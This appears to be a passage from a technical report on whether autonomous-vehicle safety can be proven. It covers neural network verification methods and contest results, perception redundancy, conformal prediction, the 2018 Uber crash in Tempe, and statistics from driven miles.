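Much of the research deals with networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU is a unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. This small network has one input, *x*, and two ReLUs:

*y* = ReLU(*x* + 1) − ReLU(*x*)

Suppose *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, and an engineer wants to know the range of *y*. Testing a thousand values of *x* would give a good estimate but no proof. Bound propagation instead starts with the whole range of *x* and, in its simplest form, computes an interval for each step of the network. Since *x* + 1 lies between 0 and 2, the first ReLU gives 0 to 2, while the second gives 0 to 1. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives a minimum of 0 − 1 and a maximum of 2 − 0, so *y* must lie between −1 and 2.

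This bound is correct but loose, because the true range is 0 to 1. The calculation paired the first ReLU's largest value, which occurs at *x* = 1, with the second's smallest value, which occurs only when *x* is zero or less, so no single input produces both. Because a loose bound still contains the true range, it can't cause an unsafe network to pass verification, but it can cause a safe one to fail. For example, this network would meet a requirement that *y* stay below 1.5, but plain intervals could not prove it.

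Splitting the range at zero makes each piece simpler. When *x* is negative, the second ReLU gives zero and *y* = *x* + 1, which runs from 0 to 1. When *x* is positive, both ReLUs output their inputs unchanged. Plain intervals would still give 0 to 2 for this half, but a program that keeps *x* as a symbol can cancel it to get *y* = (*x* + 1) − *x* = 1. Together the two halves give exactly 0 to 1.

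CROWN, a widely used method, keeps track of *x* without splitting first. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and at least α*x* for any slope α from 0 to 1. The first ReLU needs no such lines because its input, *x* + 1, is never negative. So *y* is at least (*x* + 1) − (*x* + 1)/2, which is never below 0, and at most (*x* + 1) − α*x*. A slope of 0 gives an upper limit of 2, and a slope of 1 gives the true limit of 1. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes.

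Even the best slopes often leave a gap. The network *y* = ReLU(*x*) − 2·ReLU(*x* − ½) has a maximum of ½ over the same range, but straight lines give an upper limit of ¾ at best. Splitting at zero closes this gap too. Many verifiers therefore use branch and bound. They calculate bounds, set aside every piece whose bounds prove the requirement, split the others and repeat. They can split the input range or split a ReLU into two cases, one where it passes on its input and one where it gives zero.

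### Why the work can explode

If *n* ReLUs could each be active or inactive, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty such ReLUs give about a million combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose solver may end up considering every one.

*Reluplex* (2017) postpones the splitting by treating each ReLU's input and output as separate unknowns. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, looks for a network input that breaks the requirement while ignoring whether each ReLU's two numbers match. Reluplex then repairs the mismatches one at a time. If it repairs them all, it has found a real counterexample. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the fallback when repairs to a ReLU keep failing, which is to split the problem in two, one for each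 case of that ReLU. If no case has a solution, the requirement holds. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

The 2017 paper also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is one of a large family of problems for which decades of work have produced no known method that is fast on every case. Writing a logic puzzle as a network shows why. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 for false or 1 for true, and one line of the puzzle is "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The expression 1 − ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) equals 1 when the line is true and 0 when it is false. A network with one such unit per line, and a few more to keep the inputs at 0 or 1, can produce a certain output only if the whole puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

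But NP-completeness describes the worst case, and practical problems have become much easier to solve. *Reluplex* tested its method on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that tells aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. These networks were ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 standard checks with a time limit of under two minutes per check.

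### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Those three tools were competing in VNN-COMP, an annual contest in which verifiers attempt the same problems on rented computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, up from the seven ranked a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won both times. In the main part of the 2026 contest, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

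Many of the problems concern robustness. The tool has to prove that a classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes by up to some small amount, or find a change that alters the answer. Others ask whether a controller keeps a system within safe limits, or whether the predicted remaining life of an aircraft part stays in a sensible range. A selection of α,β-CROWN's results shows how little the size of a network says about the difficulty:

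| Networks | Parameters | What has to stay the same | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct turn advice over ranges of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Class of a photograph when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of full brightness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000–7.4 million | Class of an object when the camera moves very slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
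| Traffic sign classifiers | 905,000–1.8 million | Class of a sign under small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Class of a photograph when between one pixel and all of them change | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 was the largest network in the contest. Fifteen of its 18 proofs took under 30 seconds each, but the other three took between 17 and 19 minutes, and no other tool completed all of them. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems undecided. Transformers contain more kinds of curved function than a plain ReLU network, and the lines used to bound each one fit less closely. The transformer problems also excluded any that a basic form of CROWN could prove, so the table exaggerates the difference.

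The traffic sign results matter most for driving. No tool proved a single case, and α,β-CROWN usually needed only a few seconds to find a small change that made the network misread a sign. The networks use weights and signals restricted to two values, which saves power but may also make them fragile. These failures come from the networks rather than the verifier, because each counterexample is a real input on which the network gives the wrong answer.

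Training a network to keep its bounds tight usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues tested networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in Dietterich's experiment. One network, trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255, classified 83.5 per cent of the unaltered pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify its answer for 66 per cent. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent. A car maker could hardly use a sign reader that misread four signs in ten, even if its answers were certified. Across six such networks and 60,000 checks, about 5 per cent of the checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

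### Can anyone trust the verifier?

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. One tool in the 2026 contest, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems at about a second each, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's result may be a breakthrough, but the contest could not confirm it. Under the rules, a claimed proof counts as wrong only if someone produces a valid counterexample, and the setters had removed the problems for which a standard search found one. ACT also lost points for ten answers on other problems. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

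Rounding causes a subtler problem. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Two other tools each reported 17, so each must have contradicted α,β-CROWN at least once, but no tool lost points. This is probably because of how the contest handles rounding differences between computers. It gives credit for a counterexample that is off by up to 0.0001, but doesn't use it to overturn another tool's proof. A difference that small would not matter in traffic, though an engineer would want the requirement to include some slack.

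The cruise control results also suggest that verification could help first with controllers that take a few physical quantities, such as a gap and two speeds. Engineers can specify ranges of these inputs in physical units, which they can't do as conveniently for camera images. For example, a verifier can directly use the set of all gaps from 10 to 100 metres, and people can check that range against the road.

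Current driving models also operate at a far larger scale than these tests. Guan and colleagues describe models that take in several cameras and predict how the scene will develop. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of a Tesla's input amounts to two billion tokens, roughly 13,000 times the 150,528 pixel values that go into VGG16. Tokens and pixel values are not quite the same unit, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. Most of the contest's image problems also concern a single picture rather than closed-loop driving.

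### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, September 2026) narrowed the second gap. The researchers, at Western Michigan University, trained networks to steer from a front camera in the CARLA simulator, then compared a verifier's calculations with what happened when the networks drove. They kept the task very simple. A conventional speed controller held the car at 20 mph, and the network only steered.

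They used two roads, a highway loop and an arterial road with tighter bends. For each road they trained one network only in clear conditions and another that also saw fog, night and low sun. Each network learned by copying a larger "teacher" network, which had learned from a conventional path-following program. The training included recoveries from mistakes. The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The arterial networks needed larger images to drive well and had 50,944 and 101,888 ReLUs.

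To describe fog to the verifier, the researchers rendered the same view twice from the same camera position, once clear and once foggy, and blended the two:

image(*s*) = clear + *s* × (foggy − clear), with *s* anywhere from 0 to 1

A single number, *s*, now sets the strength of the fog, and the verifier can cover its whole range. The researchers did the same for night and low sun. CROWN then bounded how far each condition could shift the network's steering from its output in the clear view. To keep the bounds tight, the researchers split the range of *s* into 16 pieces. With only four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the permitted limit.

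They derived that limit from the width of the lane. The lane was 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.16, which leaves 67 centimetres on each side. If the steering is off by an angle *e* (in radians) for *T* seconds, a car at speed *v* with wheelbase *L* moves sideways by about

*v*²*T*²*e*/2*L*.

They set *T* to 1.85 seconds, so an error of about 0.84 degrees would carry the car the full 67 centimetres. Since the drift grows with the square of the speed, the limit at 60 mph would be only about 0.09 degrees over the same time. A brief error that reverses itself does little harm, so they compared the limit with the average steering error over the lap instead of the worst single frame. They called a network "certified" (not in the regulatory sense) for a condition if no choice of strengths along the road could push the average past the limit.

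Each network drove three laps in each condition. The results in clear conditions say nothing about the verifier, because it measures every disturbance from the clear view. The other twelve were:

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained in clear conditions | Stayed in lane; certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
| Highway, trained in all four | Stayed in lane; certified | Stayed in lane; certified | Stayed in lane; certified |
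| Arterial, trained in clear conditions | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
| Arterial, trained in all four | Stayed in lane; not certified | Stayed in lane; not certified | Stayed in lane; certified |

The verifier's verdict matches whether the car stayed in its lane in ten of the twelve cases, and the verifier never certified a network that left its lane. The highway results are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose the 1.85 seconds based on when cars began to leave the lane on that road. They then used the same value on the arterial road, where four of the six cases match. The one arterial network that the verifier certified, in low sun, drifted as far as 2.19 feet from the centre of its lane, which was the entire margin.

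### A failure between the test cases

In fog, the arterial network trained in clear conditions had its largest average steering error at a strength of 0.41, where it reached 1.01 times the limit. At full strength the error was 0.69 of the limit, so a check there alone would have passed the network. The pattern was stronger in low sun, where the error was 1.87 times the limit at a strength of 0.60 and 0.37 of the limit at full strength. Checking the whole range exposed both problems, which an ordinary test campaign could have missed by trying only clear air and thick fog.

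Ghalan and colleagues say that these intermediate errors explain why the network left its lane on every lap. But the laps took place in full fog, where the calculated error was within the limit, and nobody has yet driven the network at the intermediate strengths. The car's failure in full fog therefore suggests that the average error left something out. An error to the left on one bend may have cancelled an error to the right on another. The car may also have drifted outside the recorded route, where the images were different and the steering was worse. Refusing the certificate was correct, but the errors that led to the refusal may not be the ones that made the car leave its lane.

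The two disagreements in the table went the other way. The arterial network trained in all four conditions drove cleanly in fog and at night, and no single strength of either condition broke the limit. The verifier, however, allowed a different strength at each of the 133 positions it checked along the road. With strengths that all pushed the steering in the same direction, the error reached 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. The researchers found actual combinations of strengths that produce these errors, so neither figure is a result of loose bounds.

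Real fog comes in patches, but it is very unlikely to vary in density across 133 positions in exactly the pattern that misleads one network. The set of conditions was therefore broader than the range the car would meet. Even with only ten strengths at each position, there would be 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to test by driving, and the verifier covered them all in a few minutes on one graphics processor. How much that matters depends on how many of those combinations could happen.

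There is still some reason to take the refusals seriously, because the network that drove cleanly may have been close to failing. The researchers trained 16 more networks for the arterial road in all four conditions and applied a stricter driving test, which none of them passed. Every network that reached the fog test failed it. Even the teacher used at least 70 per cent of the lane margin in fog.

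### Writing down the weather

Ghalan and colleagues conclude that verification is limited by how disturbances are described, not by the power of the solvers. Their study supports this only in part. They specially trained small networks because verification takes more computation as networks grow. Deeper networks also gave looser bounds, 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower networks with the same number of ReLUs. A developer with a far larger and deeper network would probably reach the solver's limits first.

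With a faster solver, an engineer would still have to specify the set of images to check. The usual set, in which every pixel may change by a small amount, is easy to define and may be adequate for faint sensor noise, but fog and darkness change many pixels by much more. A set wide enough to include a night-time image would also include enormous numbers of images that no camera could take, and a network that drives well at night could fail on some of them.

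The researchers tried three other descriptions before settling on blends. A standard formula for fog produced images that looked much like CARLA's, but the network reacted to them far more strongly than to the rendered fog. A collection of real photographs paired each bad-weather view with a clear one from a separate drive, so the camera position and surroundings differed as well as the weather. They also gave up on rain because CARLA draws it partly at random, which leaves no fixed rainy image to blend towards.

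The blends have a similar weakness, because real fog hides distant things more than near ones. Suppose thick fog leaves only 4 per cent of the contrast of a distant lane marking. Fog of half the density would leave about 20 per cent, but an even blend of the clear and foggy images leaves 52 per cent. A blend with a strength of 0.41 therefore does not exactly match any real fog, so a proof about the blends does not cover the images a car would see in fog.

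Another approach is to generate the images with a second network. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, this generator turns five numbers into an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether another network estimates that distance correctly. α,β-CROWN decided 20 of the 21 cases, proving eight and finding counterexamples in 12. This approach avoids most of the impossible images, but the proof covers only what the generator can draw, which may not include a trailer with a ladder sticking out. The indoor classifiers in the earlier table instead used images computed from a detailed 3D scan. That makes the disturbance realistic, but the example movements are only 0.01 mm and 0.00025°, far smaller than the shaking of a camera on a moving car.

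AI can now write a verifier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude write vibecheck over two months, and the tool came second in the 2026 contest, losing no points for wrong answers. But the contest supplied exact requirements to prove, whereas nobody has yet stated exactly which images a car's camera might record in the rain.

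## Does a proof about driving decisions survive errors in perception?

A proof about following distance covers only the vehicles that perception reports. If a car's detector misses a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead, the safety check has no gap to measure, and the car drives on at full speed without breaking any of its rules.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which argues for RSS, acknowledges that the method needs accurate positions and speeds for other road users. If the rest of the car works and RSS's assumptions hold, only a sensing failure could lead to a safety incident.

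Trained networks do most of the sensing, so the engineered guarantee is subject to their uncertainty. The chance that the car causes a crash in a given hour is at most the chance of a dangerous perception error plus the chance that some other assumption fails, such as the one about tyre grip. If engineers can show only that dangerous perception errors happen less than once in 100,000 hours, the proof cannot guarantee a lower rate than that for crashes the car causes.

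### Errors that a margin can absorb

Many perception errors are harmless. If the sensors miss an object 50 metres off the side of the road, the car drives no differently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a car that is a tenth of a second late in detecting a slower vehicle 100 metres ahead will drive almost exactly as it would have without the delay.

Engineers can also allow for small measurement errors. In the earlier RSS example, both cars were travelling at 20 metres per second. If the front car is actually travelling at 18, the safe gap is nearly 5 metres longer. A designer who knows that estimates of its speed can be wrong by 2 metres per second can therefore add 5 metres to the gap.

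The size of a perception error is a poor guide to how much it matters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car has to start braking at 3 metres per second squared if the vehicle is in its lane, but can carry on if the vehicle is on the roadside. Mistaking one position for the other may be an error of only 5 metres, about 3 per cent of the distance.

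"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" divides dangerous perception errors into two kinds. In a safety-critical miss, the system treats a dangerous situation as safe. In a safety-critical ghost, it treats a safe situation as dangerous, and the car may brake hard at speed with another vehicle close behind.

### Three sensing systems and a vote

Their target is one accident from such mistakes per billion hours of driving. An American driver spends under 300 hours a year on the road, so at that rate one person would average one such accident about every 3.3 million years.

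Because testing alone could hardly demonstrate such a low rate, they propose three sensing systems, each built independently on a different technology, with a majority vote on whether the situation is dangerous. The car then misses a danger only if at least two systems miss it. If each system misses with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, any particular pair fails together with probability *p*². There are three pairs, so the vote fails with probability of about 3*p*², or 3 × 10⁻⁸ for *p* = 10⁻⁴.

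This is a large improvement over a single system, but it is still 30 times the target. Ghosts double the total to 6*p*², so each system would need a *p* of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to meet the target. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers could demonstrate that with about 230,000 examples per system and no errors, which fits the paper's estimate of "order of 10⁵". However, the paper uses hours and examples somewhat interchangeably. If an hour of driving contains ten separate situations in which a miss would be dangerous, the target for each situation must be ten times stricter.

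Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence between systems by multiplying the result by a factor *c*, which lets two systems fail together up to *c* times as often as independent ones would. They expect *c* to be modest because the sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras but has little effect on radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but seldom a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it may make the camera miss an object and the lidar report one that isn't there, and the vote counts those errors separately. This is a reasonable argument from physics, but it comes with no measured value of *c*.

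### One failure in a hundred with a shared cause

Suppose that 1 per cent of each system's failures have a cause that makes all three systems fail at once. Such failures occur with probability 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. That is about 33 times the 3 × 10⁻⁸ probability calculated for independent failures, and it corresponds to a *c* of about 100.

More sensors would not help. With five systems and a majority of three, independent failures would defeat the vote only about once in 100 billion situations, but the shared cause would still defeat it once in a million. To reduce that to once in a billion, engineers would have to ensure that no more than one failure in 100,000 had a shared cause.

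Causes of error that affect more than one type of sensor are easy to find. *Methodology for a Statistical Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes earlier research that identified reflective and transparent objects as hazards for both cameras and lidar. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort sensor faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these, and find that earlier studies had hardly examined the combinations. A scratched lens affects one camera, but a timing error between sensors can corrupt their combined data even when each sensor works.

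A car with three sensors may also have fewer than three ways to check a given fact. A camera can read the colour of a traffic light, but radar and lidar cannot, so they cannot correct the camera if it is wrong. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers instead of by the number of sensors.

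Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, worked out how much shared failures matter for testing. If two systems each fail with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail together with probability of about

ρ*p* + *p*².

When *p* is small, the first term is much larger than the second unless ρ is equally small. With a correlation of only 0.01, adding a second system reduces the failure rate at most a hundredfold, however good both systems are. Under the paper's most optimistic assumptions, direct evidence that a car's perception is safe enough would require 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent systems would cut that to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion.

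They then measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or CIFAR-10 photographs. Giving the two networks different designs made almost no difference, but training them on separate data lowered the correlation for letters from 0.71 to about 0.58. On the one-eighth of images where the networks were most confident, the correlation was at least 0.99, so a second network would have caught almost none of the first one's confident mistakes.

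These were toy tasks in which both networks received the same image, so the figures do not apply to a camera and a radar. When Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by giving the networks views of a three-dimensional digit from different sides, the correlation between errors fell further, but not enough to give the full benefit of independence. They could also train networks to make uncorrelated errors, but this made the networks less accurate.

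Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as many examples as testing the combined system directly. Voting can therefore make a car much safer without making its safety much easier to prove. Berk et al. (2017) were more hopeful, showing that road testing a voting system is feasible if its sensors' errors depend only weakly on each other. But Berk et al. (2018) still listed measuring that dependence across sensor technologies as a problem that nobody had fully solved.

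### How often camera and lidar miss the same object

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide such a measurement for cameras and lidar in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and checked which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column below is the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both detectors would miss an object if their failures were independent.

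| Distance from the car | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Overall, the two detectors missed the same object about one and a half times as often as independent detectors would have, which is a correlation of about 0.4. This is partly because distant objects are hard for both, but joint misses are also more common than independence would predict within every distance band. Small size is another likely shared cause. Both detectors missed 37.1 per cent of pedestrians and 46 per cent of bicycles, compared with 23 per cent of cars. The physical argument for independence was about fog and metal, and it does not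 cover objects that are too small or too far away for either sensor.

The miss rates themselves are weak evidence about commercial cars. Cao and colleagues used research detectors, counted a badly placed box as a miss and judged each moment separately, whereas a car has many chances to detect an object as it approaches. They also left out radar, which may fail for different reasons. The ratio of one and a half comes from high miss rates, and it could be much larger or smaller for the rare failures of a good system. If the correlation stayed at 0.4 while each system's miss rate fell to 10⁻⁴, both would miss together about 4,000 times as often as independent systems would.

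The two sensors back each other up best at close range. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found that the objects both sensors cover well in nuScenes tend to be very close to the car. But in the RSS example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 65 metres to stop for a stationary vehicle, and beyond 50 metres both of Cao and colleagues' detectors found only 19.1 per cent of objects.

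### Putting a stated error rate on a prediction

Once the car has detected a pedestrian, a learned predictor may estimate where that person will be in two seconds. Conformal prediction lets engineers find out how far to trust that estimate without understanding the network.

Suppose engineers have 99 recorded predictions of where a person would go, none of them used in training. They measure how far each prediction was from the person's actual position and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The 90th is 1.2 metres, so the car draws a circle with a radius of 1.2 metres around each new prediction and stays out of it. If a new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90 per cent chance of being among the first 90, in which case the person is inside the circle.

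The guarantee holds for any predictor, but a bad one produces large circles. The guarantee is also an average over all pedestrians. If nine in ten are adults, the circles could contain 95 per cent of adults and only 45 per cent of children and still reach 90 per cent overall.

The engineers also need more data for stricter failure rates. A rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 recorded cases, and a rate of 1 in a billion requires about a billion. If the detector misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian gets no circle.

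Distribution shift breaks the guarantee, because a new error is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones. If the engineers recorded adults at midday and the car then drives past a school at closing time, perhaps 30 per cent of the errors will exceed 1.2 metres, so the circles will hold only 70 per cent of people. The engineers could not detect this drop from the original calculation.

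Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, tested a remedy in simulation. A car drove along a two-lane corridor with one vehicle coming towards it in the same lane and another travelling alongside in the other lane. They created ten test environments by making the other vehicles slightly faster and changing where they were heading. They wanted the car's prediction regions to contain both vehicles for the whole run in at least 90 per cent of runs.

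A car that planned once and kept to its plan had frequent safety violations when the regions were calibrated only on the original conditions. In the improved versions, the car measured the other vehicles' sideways speed, and a generative model produced synthetic prediction errors to match that speed. This alone did not prevent violations. When the researchers also enlarged the regions to allow for differences between the synthetic and real errors, the car met the 90 per cent target in all ten environments, with almost no collisions. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions, even when the regions were too small.

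The guarantee for the enlarged regions holds only if the engineers have a valid upper limit on how far conditions can shift. Here the researchers knew to measure sideways speed, and they trained the generative model on every other one of the ten environments. Dietterich's objection about open worlds still applies to changes that nobody thought to measure.

The method also has to run faster. Rahaman and colleagues report computing times of under half a second per step and consider that practical, but the simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second.

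### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A car can also detect somebody in good time and still give its planner a false picture. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its driving system reported no sensor failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

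| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the left lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
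| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it had no record of the pedestrian's steady movement across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have predicted by default that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross, and would have had to infer this from her continuous movement.

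The classifier mislabelled the pedestrian, and hand-written rules then turned those errors into a false prediction of her path. The rules governed what passed from the classifier to the path predictor, the kind of interface that engineered systems rely on. Even a perfectly verified planner could have approved the SUV's path, because its input would have described an object standing still or moving along the next lane. A vote among sensors on whether something was there would not have helped, since radar and lidar had both detected her. A checker that expected people to cross lawfully could also have approved the path, because she was crossing where Arizona law did not allow it.

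The car still had room to stop 2.6 seconds before impact. It was travelling at about 20 metres per second and, based on the recorded speeds, was roughly 50 metres away. It needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's own limits on how hard and how suddenly the system could brake.

The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but another written rule then delayed its response. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system did not warn the operator when this second began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as possible just to make a crash less severe. The SUV hit her at 39 miles per hour.

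The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, which removed a separate layer of protection. The vehicle was still in development and depended on a human operator, so the crash is weak evidence of how well a finished engineered system would perform.

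The modular design made the fault easy to trace because each stage recorded a label and a predicted path. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a crash. The company told investigators that the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). That was Uber's own estimate, for a crash its engineers had already studied in detail. But before the car drove in Tempe, engineers could have written and tested a requirement that a change of label must not erase measured movement.

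## Can driven miles bound the risk?

A count of real crashes covers every cause, including the perception errors that a proof about planning leaves out. Setting a tighter upper limit on the crash rate requires more miles.

### How many miles it takes

Statisticians call the 3/*n* limit the rule of three. It applies after *n* miles without a crash. The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded up.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this kind of calculation to deaths. It started from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement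 to about 435 million miles, because the upper limit after one death is 4.7/*n*.

All that driving would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If they were 20 per cent safer, the expected number of deaths over 275 million miles would be about 2.4, compared with 3 for human drivers, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Over 9.2 billion miles, the expected numbers would be 80 and 100. The fleet's count would typically vary by about nine, the square root of 80, so a gap of 20 would begin to be distinguishable from chance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating safety could take anywhere from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and that developers could not do it by test driving before release.

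Large improvements are much easier to show. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would have about a 74 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

Safety targets borrowed from aviation are too strict to verify by driving. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can measure such low failure rates by testing. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix them, still require enormous amounts of testing. Running several separately written programs together does not solve the problem either, because calculating their combined reliability requires assuming that they fail independently. To support Mobileye's target of one accident per billion hours, an operator would need to drive 75 billion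 miles at 25 mph without an accident.

### Starting with some confidence

Conservative Bayesian methods, which come from research on software reliability, let engineers combine the mileage with what they knew before the driving began. Suppose their analysis of a design leaves them 90 per cent confident that its death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, *q*. The calculation then assumes the worst that fits this belief. With probability 0.9 the rate is exactly *q*/10, and otherwise it is just above *q*, where a car that fails the standard is most likely to keep a clean record. After *n* miles without a death, the engineers' confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver is at least

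0.9e^(−*qn*/10) / [0.9e^(−*qn*/10) + 0.1e^(−*qn*)].

This reaches 95 per cent after about 76 million miles, instead of 275 million. But engineers who began only 50 per cent confident would need 300 million miles, more than the rule of three requires. The reduction comes entirely from the initial confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can justify much initial confidence in a learned component, so most of the evidence for a car that relies on one has to come from driving.

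### Waymo's first 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range for the reduction |
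|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's percentages and differences. The ranges reflect chance variation in Waymo's count but not uncertainty in the human rate, so they are too narrow.

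The reductions differ greatly by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, a fall of only 48 per cent, and these crashes made up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car ahead but has less control over whether the car behind stops in time.

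Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers covering 7.1 million and later 56.7 million miles. They take human crashes from police records and human mileage from state data, count only passenger vehicles, and exclude freeways. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, where Waymo does much of its driving, so they weight the human crash rate in each part of a city by Waymo's mileage there.

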